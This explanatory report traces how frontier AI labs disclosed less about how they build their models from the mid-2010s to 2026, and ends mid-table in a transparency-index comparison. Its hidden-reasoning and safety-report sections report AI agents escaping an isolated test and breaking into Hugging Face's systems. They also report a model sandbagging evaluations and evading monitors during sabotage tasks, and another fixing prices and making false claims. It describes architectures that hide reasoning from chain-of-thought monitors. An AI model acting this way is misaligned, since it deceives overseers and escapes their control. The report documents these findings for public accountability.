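# How openly frontier AI labs share technical details, and how disclosure has declined since the mid-2010s

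## What a lab can disclose, and what was usual in the mid-2010s

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. These labs now disclose little about how they build their best models. They publish more about the safety tests they run on them, and chip designers, which now include OpenAI, explain a good deal about their hardware. Ten years ago, a company with a record-breaking model normally published its design and training settings, often with the code. The decline looks steeper for some details than for others, since companies in the mid-2010s also withheld some information.

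### Items and channels

Technical disclosure means public information about how a developer designed and made a model or a chip. For a model, it covers nine items, and a developer can release or withhold each one separately.

| Item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture: the arrangement of the network's layers and connections | Build a network of the same shape and test which design choices matter |
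| Parameter count: how many numbers the model learned in training, the usual measure of its size | Estimate the memory and chips the model needs, and so roughly what it costs to run |
| Training data | Check whether test questions leaked into training, look for bias or copyrighted work, train another model on the same material |
| Training compute: the total arithmetic of the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) | Judge whether a gain came from a better method or from more arithmetic |
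| Training method: the procedure and its settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps | Repeat the run without a long search for settings that work |
| Code | Rerun the experiment and see details that the prose left out |
| Weights: the trained parameters themselves | Run, probe and adapt the model without paying to train it |
| Hardware: the kind and number of chips, and how long they ran | Work out the training compute and judge who else could afford the run |
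| Evaluations: test results and how the developer obtained them | Compare the model with others and check claims about its abilities or dangers |

The benefit of sharing code, at least, can be roughly measured. In a replication study by Gundersen and colleagues, independent researchers reached the original conclusions for six of seven papers that came with both code and data, but for only five of fifteen that came with data alone. The samples are tiny. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) apply these two rates to a much larger survey and call the resulting estimate highly uncertain.

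Technical details reach the public through several channels. Conference papers go through peer review, and reviewers can ask for missing settings. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019. A preprint is a paper posted on a public server such as arXiv, either before peer review or without it. A technical report is a developer's account of its own model, usually without peer review, and the developer alone decides what to include. A system card (or model card) covers a released model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, but need not explain how the developer built it. Developers also release code, or weights that anyone can download. Chip designers present their hardware at engineering conferences such as Hot Chips, but seldom discuss the models that run on it.

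Disclosure is different from access, meaning permission to use a model, and from safety reporting. A lab can offer any one of them without the others. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, described its Go-playing programs in journal papers but did not give outsiders access to them. The public could use Google's later Gemini models, but Google had shared little about their inner workings, according to Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, an article for the news site Semafor; OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4 a year earlier. Anthropic told Semafor that it was still committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons, a policy that is open about safety but not about how its models are made.

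### The norm from 2015 to 2019

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. This commitment was looser than OpenAI's later reputation suggests, since it did not require publication and the list does not include training data or weights.

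Commercial labs published as well. Fortune (2015), covering OpenAI's launch, observed that researchers with commercial ties often shared their work in papers, even if business interests ultimately guided it. One reason was hiring. Albergotti recounts that big technology companies drew academics away from universities partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave the same reason in an email to his co-founders Elon Musk and Greg Brockman on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI was announced. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI came closer to building AI (quoted in UPI, 2024). Musk replied "Yup", so at least two of the founders accepted from the start that the openness might not last. OpenAI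 published both emails in March 2024, in its dispute with Musk.

The Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, is a clear example of what publication meant in practice. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a translation system in enough detail for a competent reader to rebuild it. It gave the number and width of the layers. The base model had 65 million parameters and the larger one 213 million. Both learned from standard public data, 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French ones. The paper included the optimiser's constants and the formula by which the learning rate rose for 4,000 steps and then fell, and it linked to the code. Training ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs and took 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the larger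 one.

From the hardware and the training time anyone could work out the compute. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of the rate that each GPU sustains, 9.5 trillion operations a second for the P100. For the larger model that comes to

8 GPUs × 302,400 seconds × 9.5 × 10¹² operations per second ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which is the figure in their table. A rival would have found their failed and neutral variants just as useful. The design relies on "attention heads", units that weigh how much each word bears on every other. With one head instead of eight, the system lost 0.9 points of BLEU, the usual score for machine translation. Replacing a fixed signal for word order with a learned one made almost no difference. Nobody who built on the paper had to pay for those experiments again.

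Google released more with BERT, a language model for tasks such as classifying text and answering questions. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, named their training texts (the BooksCorpus, with 800 million words, and English Wikipedia, with 2.5 billion), gave the sizes of two models (110 million and 340 million parameters), and released both the code and the trained weights. The weights mattered a great deal to anyone with a small budget, because training the larger model from scratch had taken four days on 64 of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Starting from the released weights, a reader could replicate every result in the paper in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU rented from Google.

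The BERT paper also depended on a competitor's openness. OpenAI had published the size and training settings of its language model GPT earlier in 2018, and Devlin and colleagues at Google made their smaller BERT model the same size so that they could compare the two fairly. An appendix lists how the training runs differed. Both ran for a million steps, but BERT used batches of 128,000 words against GPT's 32,000 and had Wikipedia as an extra source of text. Because the researchers knew these differences, they could run further experiments to find out how much of BERT's advantage came from its new training tasks, and they concluded that most of it did.

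Neither Google paper contains a safety evaluation. In that respect the labs of the time reported less than they do now.

### What the norm left out

In the mid-2010s, companies mainly published their methods. They often kept their data private, and sometimes their code and weights too. Google used its first TPU for about a year before announcing it. A fair baseline for measuring any later decline in disclosure is therefore open methods, often without open data.

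Google published its method but not its data in some of its work on image recognition. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained networks on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images that Google had derived from the data behind its Image Search. They found that performance on vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data. They described their method about as fully as the Transformer paper did, reporting that they trained a standard 101-layer network on 50 Nvidia K80 GPUs for roughly two months, and giving the learning rate and its schedule. But *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes JFT-300M as "an internal dataset used by Google", and outsiders could not repeat the experiment on the same images.

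In this case the missing item was the subject of the study. An earlier group had trained on up to 100 million Flickr images and had seen performance level off. Sun and colleagues suggested that their results differed because the Flickr images were less varied and had noisier labels, and because the earlier group had used smaller networks. Outsiders could test the explanation about network size with public images, but they needed JFT-300M to test the one about data quality. Researchers outside Google also trained on images that outsiders could not obtain, such as Instagram photographs, which users could view in the app but which, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, outsiders could not collect for research.

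DeepMind did not release the code or trained models for its Go programs. AlphaGo beat the professional player Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned the game without human examples. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), a team at Facebook, tried to rebuild AlphaZero from the published descriptions. They report in *ELF OpenGo* that the lack of code and models, on top of the amount of computing required, made the approach "very difficult, if not impossible" for others to reproduce. They also list details missing from DeepMind's papers. DeepMind had not specified the constant that sets how readily the search explores unfamiliar moves for either AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. The AlphaZero paper omitted the size of the store of past games from which training draws its examples. The total compute for AlphaGo Zero was unknown because DeepMind had not said how many machines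 generated the practice games.

The Facebook team, which started work early in 2018, still succeeded. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the release of the code and a trained model on 2 May of that year. Tian and colleagues describe a later training run that used 2,000 GPUs and reached superhuman strength after nine days. A published method without code was enough for another large company, but of little practical use to a university group with a few dozen chips. The Facebook model that beat four leading professionals by 20 games to 0 was an early prototype, and nobody can reproduce it because the team changed the code in the middle of training.

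By 2020, missing technical details had led to a public dispute. A team at Google Health had reported in *Nature* that its system could outperform radiologists at reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, published in the same journal, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody could check the work. The system combined three networks, and the critics listed six basic training settings for each. They marked eight of the eighteen entries as missing, including the learning rate for two networks. The Google team had withheld its code, saying that it depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware. The critics said the omissions turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

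The Google authors replied in the same issue and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They said that researchers could apply for access to the larger, British dataset, but that the American one was not theirs to share. They refused to release the code, arguing that most of the system built on software Google had already made public and that the rest had little scientific value. They gave several reasons for withholding the weights: regulators might class the model as a medical device, a trained network can leak information about the patients in its training data, and medical technology "must remain a sustainable venture". The argument about patients is specific to medicine, but the commercial one applies to any model that a company hopes to sell.

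The field as a whole looked different from these well-known cases at rich companies. Coakley and colleagues used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. In 2014, 68% of the empirical papers used an open dataset, but only 13% offered open code. By 2024 the figures were 91% and 69%. Papers with at least one industry author were documented less thoroughly than academic papers through 2017 and more thoroughly from 2018 on, though the difference over the whole period was not statistically significant.

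Conference papers therefore became more open in the same years that, by most accounts, the leading labs became less so. The two trends are compatible. The survey counts a paper as having open code if it mentions a link, whether or not the code is complete or still available. More importantly, it leaves out models whose developers never submit a paper. The share of papers with industry authors has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that what companies still send to conferences may be essentially academic research whose code has little competitive value. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University, who helped set up an index of developers' transparency, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published many papers, but that the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

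## How the leading labs' model reports lost technical detail

The reports that labs publish with their models show fairly precisely when the technical detail disappeared. OpenAI described most of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google described PaLM even more fully in 2022. In spring 2023, within two months of each other, both companies stopped disclosing the size of their best models, and neither has resumed. Anthropic never disclosed the size of its best models. Over the same years, all three companies wrote more and more about safety tests.

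### From GPT-2 to PaLM

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). OpenAI's GPT-2 paper described the architecture and explained that the team had collected the text by following links recommended by Reddit users. It did not state the hardware used or the length of the training run, so outsiders could not work out how much compute the training took. OpenAI also withheld the dataset and the training code, and it released the weights in stages over the year because it feared misuse.

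*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described the next model, GPT-3, in much more detail. It gave the dimensions of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters in 96 layers) and of seven smaller versions, with the batch size and learning rate for each. An appendix added the optimiser's constants and how the learning rate rose and fell during training.

Their description of the data was almost as thorough. A table lists five sources and the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in each. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the training mix, because the team sampled more often from sources it considered better. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. The appendix gives the rule for filtering the Common Crawl pages.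 A classifier scored each page by its resemblance to curated text, and the team kept the page if a random number, drawn from a distribution that the appendix specifies, exceeded one minus the score. This rule kept mostly high-scoring pages, along with a few that were unlike the curated text.

Brown and colleagues also reported a mistake that anyone comparing GPT-3 with a rival model needed to know about. They had tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They measured the overlap for each test and dropped several whose questions were almost all in the training data.

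The GPT-3 paper still left out some details. It describes two of the five training data sources only as "internet-based books corpora", and the larger of them has 55 billion tokens, more than eighteen times as many as the Wikipedia dataset. OpenAI trained the model on a cluster of Nvidia V100 GPUs provided by Microsoft, but the paper does not give the number of GPUs or how long they ran. OpenAI did not release the weights.

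Outsiders could calculate the training compute anyway, from the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six comes from counting operations. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each parameter, and each intermediate value in the network, were slightly different. Each of these two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. The total is three times two, or six operations for each parameter and token. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens in training, so

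6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues used the same method with the unrounded parameter count, 174.6 billion, and got 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. That is nearly 14,000 times the compute used to train the larger Transformer of 2017.

The rule ignores the attention operation, which typically used less than a tenth of the compute in models of this period. It also counts only the parameters that a token passes through. In T5, an earlier Google model, each token used half the network, so Brown and colleagues counted three operations per parameter instead of six. The distinction matters more for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. An outsider needs the active count, not just the total, to apply the rule to such a model.

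Google's paper on PaLM, published in April 2022, reported that the model had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives about 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which can be checked against Google's own figure of 2.56 × 10²⁴. The paper also gave the number of chips (6,144 of Google's fourth-generation TPUs), their utilisation (the share of their peak arithmetic rate that the job achieved, about 46%), and the share of each type of text in the training data. It reported that the model's error had jumped suddenly on about twenty occasions during training, and that each time the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and skipped a few hundred batches of data. Google did not release the weights or the dataset, but no later report from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has described a flagship model so fully.

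### GPT-4 and PaLM 2

OpenAI announced GPT-4 eleven months later. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two sentences on how the company made the model. GPT-4 is a "Transformer-style" network that predicts the next token. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving no "further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", the dataset or the training method.

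The calculation used for GPT-3 cannot be repeated for GPT-4 because the GPT-4 report gives neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens. The method used for the 2017 Transformer does not work either, because it requires the number of chips and the training time, which the report also omits.

The report comes closest to the compute in a section on predicting performance. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI forecast how well the finished model would predict text. It fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models:

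L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the model's final error, C is the training compute and c is the error that would remain however much compute one added. The smaller models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was accurate. This was a useful result to publish, because it told other developers that they could plan a very expensive run from cheap ones. But OpenAI drew the chart with GPT-4's own compute as the unit, so that GPT-4 sits at 1, and it did not give the values of a, b and c. A reader can see that the method worked but cannot recover any absolute number.

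The report gives details of the training data mainly where they affected a test score. OpenAI disclosed that the data included part of the practice set for GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Parts of another test, BIG-bench, had entered the data by accident, so OpenAI left that test out of its results. The report gives many test results, including scores for more than thirty exams and exam sections, from the bar exam to a sommelier's certificate. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share further technical details privately with outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

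Google made the same change in May 2023, thirteen months after the PaLM paper. In its PaLM 2 report, it said that the largest version was significantly smaller than PaLM and used more training compute, but gave neither figure. It listed the types of text in the training data but, unlike the PaLM paper, did not give the percentage of each. If both models pass every token through the whole network, a smaller one can use more compute only by training on more text, so PaLM 2 must have trained on more than PaLM's 780 billion tokens. Google still published general findings about training. The report included experiments with much smaller models on how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and amount of text.

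### The Gemini and Claude documents

Google's later reports still included some facts about design and hardware. The Gemini 1.0 report of December 2023 gave parameter counts only for the two smallest versions, which run on phones. It named two generations of TPU but left out the number of chips. With Gemini 1.5, in February 2024, Google revealed that it had switched to a mixture of experts. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) confirmed that the next generation used the same design and stated that Google had trained the models on fifth-generation TPUs in groups of 8,960 chips. None of these reports gives the number of active parameters, the number of tokens or the length of the training run, so an engineer cannot apply the compute rule.

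Anthropic had no comparable period of openness about its flagship models. Several of the GPT-3 paper's authors founded the company in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 research, but its reports on Claude models have never been as detailed as that paper. The Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, named categories of training data and the cloud companies whose hardware Anthropic used. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic described a mixture of public data, private data and data from users who had agreed to its use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, notes that Anthropic's web crawler follows robots.txt, the standard file websites use to ask crawlers to stay out, and avoids password-protected pages. These details cover how Anthropic collects data, but not which sources it used or how much it took from each.

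The 2026 documents include very little about how the companies made their models. The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs. The first is a single sentence stating that OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The second describes in general terms how all of OpenAI's reasoning models learn, and the third is a note on comparing test scores. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which would be true of any model from a leading lab.

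Google's 14-page card for Gemini 4 Argon is similar. Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises the card's account of the data and methods in one line, as the usual variety of sources and typical types of method. The card also names the hardware, Google's TPUs, and the software that ran on them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page, which lists these documents, describes them as overviews of "how an advanced AI model was designed and evaluated", but Argon's card gives little detail about the design.

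The decline has not been completely steady. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it includes more information than earlier cards, particularly about training data. But the company's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card (August 2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the data processing, hardware and software. Anthropic published a separate *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 alongside the model's system card. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which checks the company's disclosures item by item, also found a mixture. It records that website owners can keep their pages out of Gemini's training, but gives Google zero for disclosing what it uses from customers of its own products.

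The table shows what the developers' main documents for each model contain. "Types only" means the developer named kinds of data, such as web pages or code, but gave no amounts.

| Model | Parameters | Data | Compute | Hardware | Method | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web text | Not given | Not given | Architecture, some settings | Separate reports on misuse |
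| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, five sources with shares | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | V100 GPUs, number not given | Detailed settings | About five pages on misuse, bias and energy |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens, share of each type | 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6,144 TPUs | Detailed settings, training faults | Bias and toxic language |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not given | "Public" and "licensed" | Not given | Not given | General terms | Long system card |
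| PaLM 2 (2023) | Fewer than PaLM | Types only | More than PaLM | TPUs, number not given | General terms | Bias and toxic language |
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Two smallest versions only | Types only | Not given | TPUs, number not given | General terms | Section of the report |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Not given | Types only | Not given | TPUs in groups of 4,096 | Mixture of experts | Section of the report |
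| Claude 3 (2024) | Not given | Types only | Not given | Cloud providers named | General terms | Bias and catastrophic risks |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Not given | Types only | Not given | TPUs in groups of 8,960 | Mixture of experts | Includes dangerous capabilities |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Not given | Separate public summary | Not given | No chip count | General terms | Main subject of the card |
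| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Not given | "Diverse datasets" | Not given | Not given | General terms | Main subject of the card |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Not given | Types only | Not given | TPUs, number not given | General terms | Separate report of 217 pages |

### Hidden reasoning

Until 2024, labs mostly withheld facts about how they made their models, but they then began to withhold part of what the models wrote as well. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and some problems need more steps than one pass allows. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the solution that became standard from 2024, in which the model writes its intermediate results on a scratchpad, reads them back and continues, as many times as it needs to. This text is called its chain of thought. Developers introduced it to make models better at hard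 problems, but it also proved useful for safety, because people could read the text, or have other models read it, to look for dangerous plans.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first major product to generate a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI showed users only a summary of that chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic and Google at first showed their models' reasoning in full, but both switched to summaries in May 2025, Anthropic with Claude 4 and Google with Gemini 2.5.

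A summary is enough for a customer who wants to know roughly how the model reached its answer, but it may omit details a researcher needs, such as whether the model considered cheating. The raw text can be valuable evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Vietnamese news site Soha reported in *Mô hình AI mới của OpenAI khiến chuyên gia an ninh* that records of the agents' reasoning became an important tool for finding out why they had done it. Investigators need the developer's permission to read such records.

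The public therefore depends on the labs to learn how far it can trust this text. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. According to Mowshowitz, Google similarly found that Argon can often defeat monitoring if it has a reason to, but then does worse on hard tasks.

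### The reports about Astra's architecture

OpenAI did not explain in the card why Astra had become harder to monitor. The most discussed explanation came from press reports that the model used "recurrent depth". Kahn (2026) described the concern in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, published in Fortune when Astra launched on 3 September 2026. A model with recurrent depth sends its internal values through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so it can do more steps of work without adding parameters. Those extra steps take the form of long lists of numbers, which researchers have only begun to learn how to read, and they do not appear on the scratchpad.

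Soha reported that Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, was extremely worried. Shlegeris did not know how much harder Astra was to monitor than earlier models, but thought that heavier use of the same technique could seriously damage monitoring. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that OpenAI might next move almost all of a model's reasoning into this unreadable form. Soha added that Astra reportedly makes only limited use of the technique and that its chain of thought is still readable.

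The Astra card does not mention recurrent depth in its safety overview or in its section on data and training, where a description of the architecture would belong. OpenAI's published statements concern the readability of the reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. He also gave a reason monitoring is getting harder that does not depend on a change in architecture. In Soha's paraphrase, stronger models can complete a complex task with fewer words, or with none, so there is less to read.

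Commentators disagreed about how much weight to give the rumors about recurrence. Astral Codex Ten wrote as if the technique was already in use. Six days after Astra's launch, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, listed it among "architecture rumors" and questioned whether it had anything to do with hidden reasoning. According to the news site Sify's summary, he argued that the technique had appeared in research for years and that nothing public confirmed that it caused the change in Astra.

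Raschka's caution seems right, though it doesn't make the worry unreasonable. In principle, an experiment could separate the two explanations by training two otherwise identical models, one with the loop and one without, and comparing how often each evades the monitors. The 2017 Transformer paper included this kind of comparison for its attention heads. Only OpenAI can run or publish one for Astra. The missing description of the architecture also leaves a gap in the safety evidence. Outsiders know from the card that monitoring got harder, but they can't tell whether OpenAI could reverse the change by giving up a design feature or whether every more capable model will have the same problem.

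### Longer safety reports, and late ones

The GPT-3 paper gave about five pages to misuse, bias and energy use. The GPT-4 report came with an extensive system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks. By 2026 the safety material was as long as a book. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives that card's length as 212 pages. The Opus 4.7 card has 232, and it covers training data in a short introduction shared with two other subjects. The summaries at the front of *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) and *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) describe each card as a collection of pre-release evaluations.

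Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows most clearly how much more space these reports give to risk than to design. Its contents page lists about one page on model training, twelve on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, seven on cyberattacks and fifteen on harmful manipulation. The part on loss of human control runs to at least thirty. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google said it had expanded the report because models were improving quickly and it needed to be more transparent and accountable to the public. The same reasons could support disclosing more about design, but Google has applied them only to risk.

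These documents contain substantive information, some of it embarrassing to the developer. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than any earlier model, partly by fixing prices and making false claims. A few facts about training also now appear in the safety sections. OpenAI disclosed that it trains Astra to resist malicious instructions by pitting it against an automated attacker. Google disclosed that it avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal, since a model might then learn to hide its plans. Competitors could use both facts, but the labs published them because they support claims about safety.

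The length of a report is a poor guide to how much a reader can check. Mowshowitz found scores in the Argon report that he could not interpret because Google had not explained what they measured. In several places Google seemed to choose the earlier model for comparison so that Argon came out ahead. It kept its account of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic described several tests in the Opus 4.5 card but withheld the results. Developers also revise these documents after publication. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first four weeks, and one change corrected health-test scores from a misconfigured evaluation. The card opens with a dated list of the changes, which is more than most research papers provide.

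Labs sometimes published a model's safety document late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within a week offered the model to free users of its app. Google had signed voluntary commitments, at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety, wanted feedback before making it generally available, and would publish the documentation when it did so.

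Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, the company said it would publish a short card for each model, one detailed technical report for each family of models once the family was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The full Gemini 2.5 report followed on 17 June, twelve weeks after the public began using the model. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that outside testers had examined its models.

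Google's reply is fair in that the company kept to the schedule it had announced. But if a safety report exists so that people can judge a model's risks, it is due when the public can first use the model. A company that decides for itself which releases to call "experimental" can postpone the report for as long as it likes. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

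OpenAI published the card for its newest flagship, Astra, on the day of the launch. The model card for Google's newest flagship, Argon, is dated 13 October 2026, the day Google opened the model to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

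## What transparency scores and model counts show

The labs' reports show what each company left out, but not whether the industry as a whole is disclosing less. Two yearly projects based at Stanford University try to measure that, and both found a decline. One scores companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models, and the other counts, among other things, how many important models are released with their code. The best-known figure, a 17-point fall in the average transparency score in 2025, overstates the decline because about two thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored.

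### How the index works

Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the first project in October 2023 with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A foundation model is a large model used as the basis for many products and tasks. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company makes public. Each yes earns one point, so a company gains as much by publishing its terms of use as by publishing its training compute.

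The indicators fall into three domains. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, compute, training stages and cost. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its architecture, tested abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators covered use after release, such as the company's rules for users, its handling of their data and its reporting of misuse.

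The researchers have twice changed how they gather information. In 2023 they searched for what ten companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to write a report answering every indicator, and fourteen did. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies but received only seven reports. They wrote six more themselves, about companies they considered too important to leave out, such as Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude also searched for information. For an average of 13 indicators per company, it found relevant material that the researchers had overlooked, and for eight it missed material they had found.

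Two team members then scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. Each company could dispute its provisional scores or supply more information. This stage raised the average score by almost ten points, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19. A company's score therefore depends a good deal on its willingness to correspond with the researchers.

The 2025 edition came out in December 2025. It was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, described it as the third in the series. It covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. No scores exist yet for Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Argon.

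### High marks for policies, low marks for data and compute

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 scores ranged from 14, for both xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, the highest in the history of the index. On average, companies earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points.

The averages for narrower topics differ more. The table gives some of Wan and colleagues' results as percentages of the available points.

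| Topic (number of indicators) | Average of 13 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data (12) | 31% | 8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 100% |
| Size and make-up of the data (5) | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Compute (9) | 26% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 100% |
| Size, architecture and related facts (4) | 38% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
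| Risks (5) | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Measures to reduce risks in the model (5) | 37% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Rules for users (5) | 69% | 60% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The first four rows, with 30 indicators in total, come closest to technical disclosure. Converted from percentages back into points, the scores show that OpenAI earned one of the 30, Anthropic four and Google five. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, earned ten. OpenAI still scored higher overall, with 35 to DeepSeek's 32, because it earned more points for safety tests and policies. For readers who want to know how a company built its model, these four rows are more useful than the total.

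Google earned its single point for compute by disclosing that it owned the computers it trained on. Nine of the thirteen companies earned that point. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute they had used. They were also the only two to give the cost of building their models, about $10 million for IBM's and $7–8 million for Writer's, which is small by the standards of the leading labs. Wan and colleagues observe that the models believed to have used the most compute are the ones whose developers disclose the least about it. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer almost every question and stay in business, but it is weak evidence about what a lab would risk by describing a frontier model.

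No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. OpenAI had measured that overlap test by test in its 2020 GPT-3 paper.

Companies can release a model's weights and still disclose little about its training data. Of the five companies with open-weight flagships, only IBM earned more than one of the five points for describing the data's size and make-up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe.

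### How much of the fall is real

The simplest way to check the fall from 58 to 40.69 is to compare the same companies across years. The researchers scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, and six of those also in 2023.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
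| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
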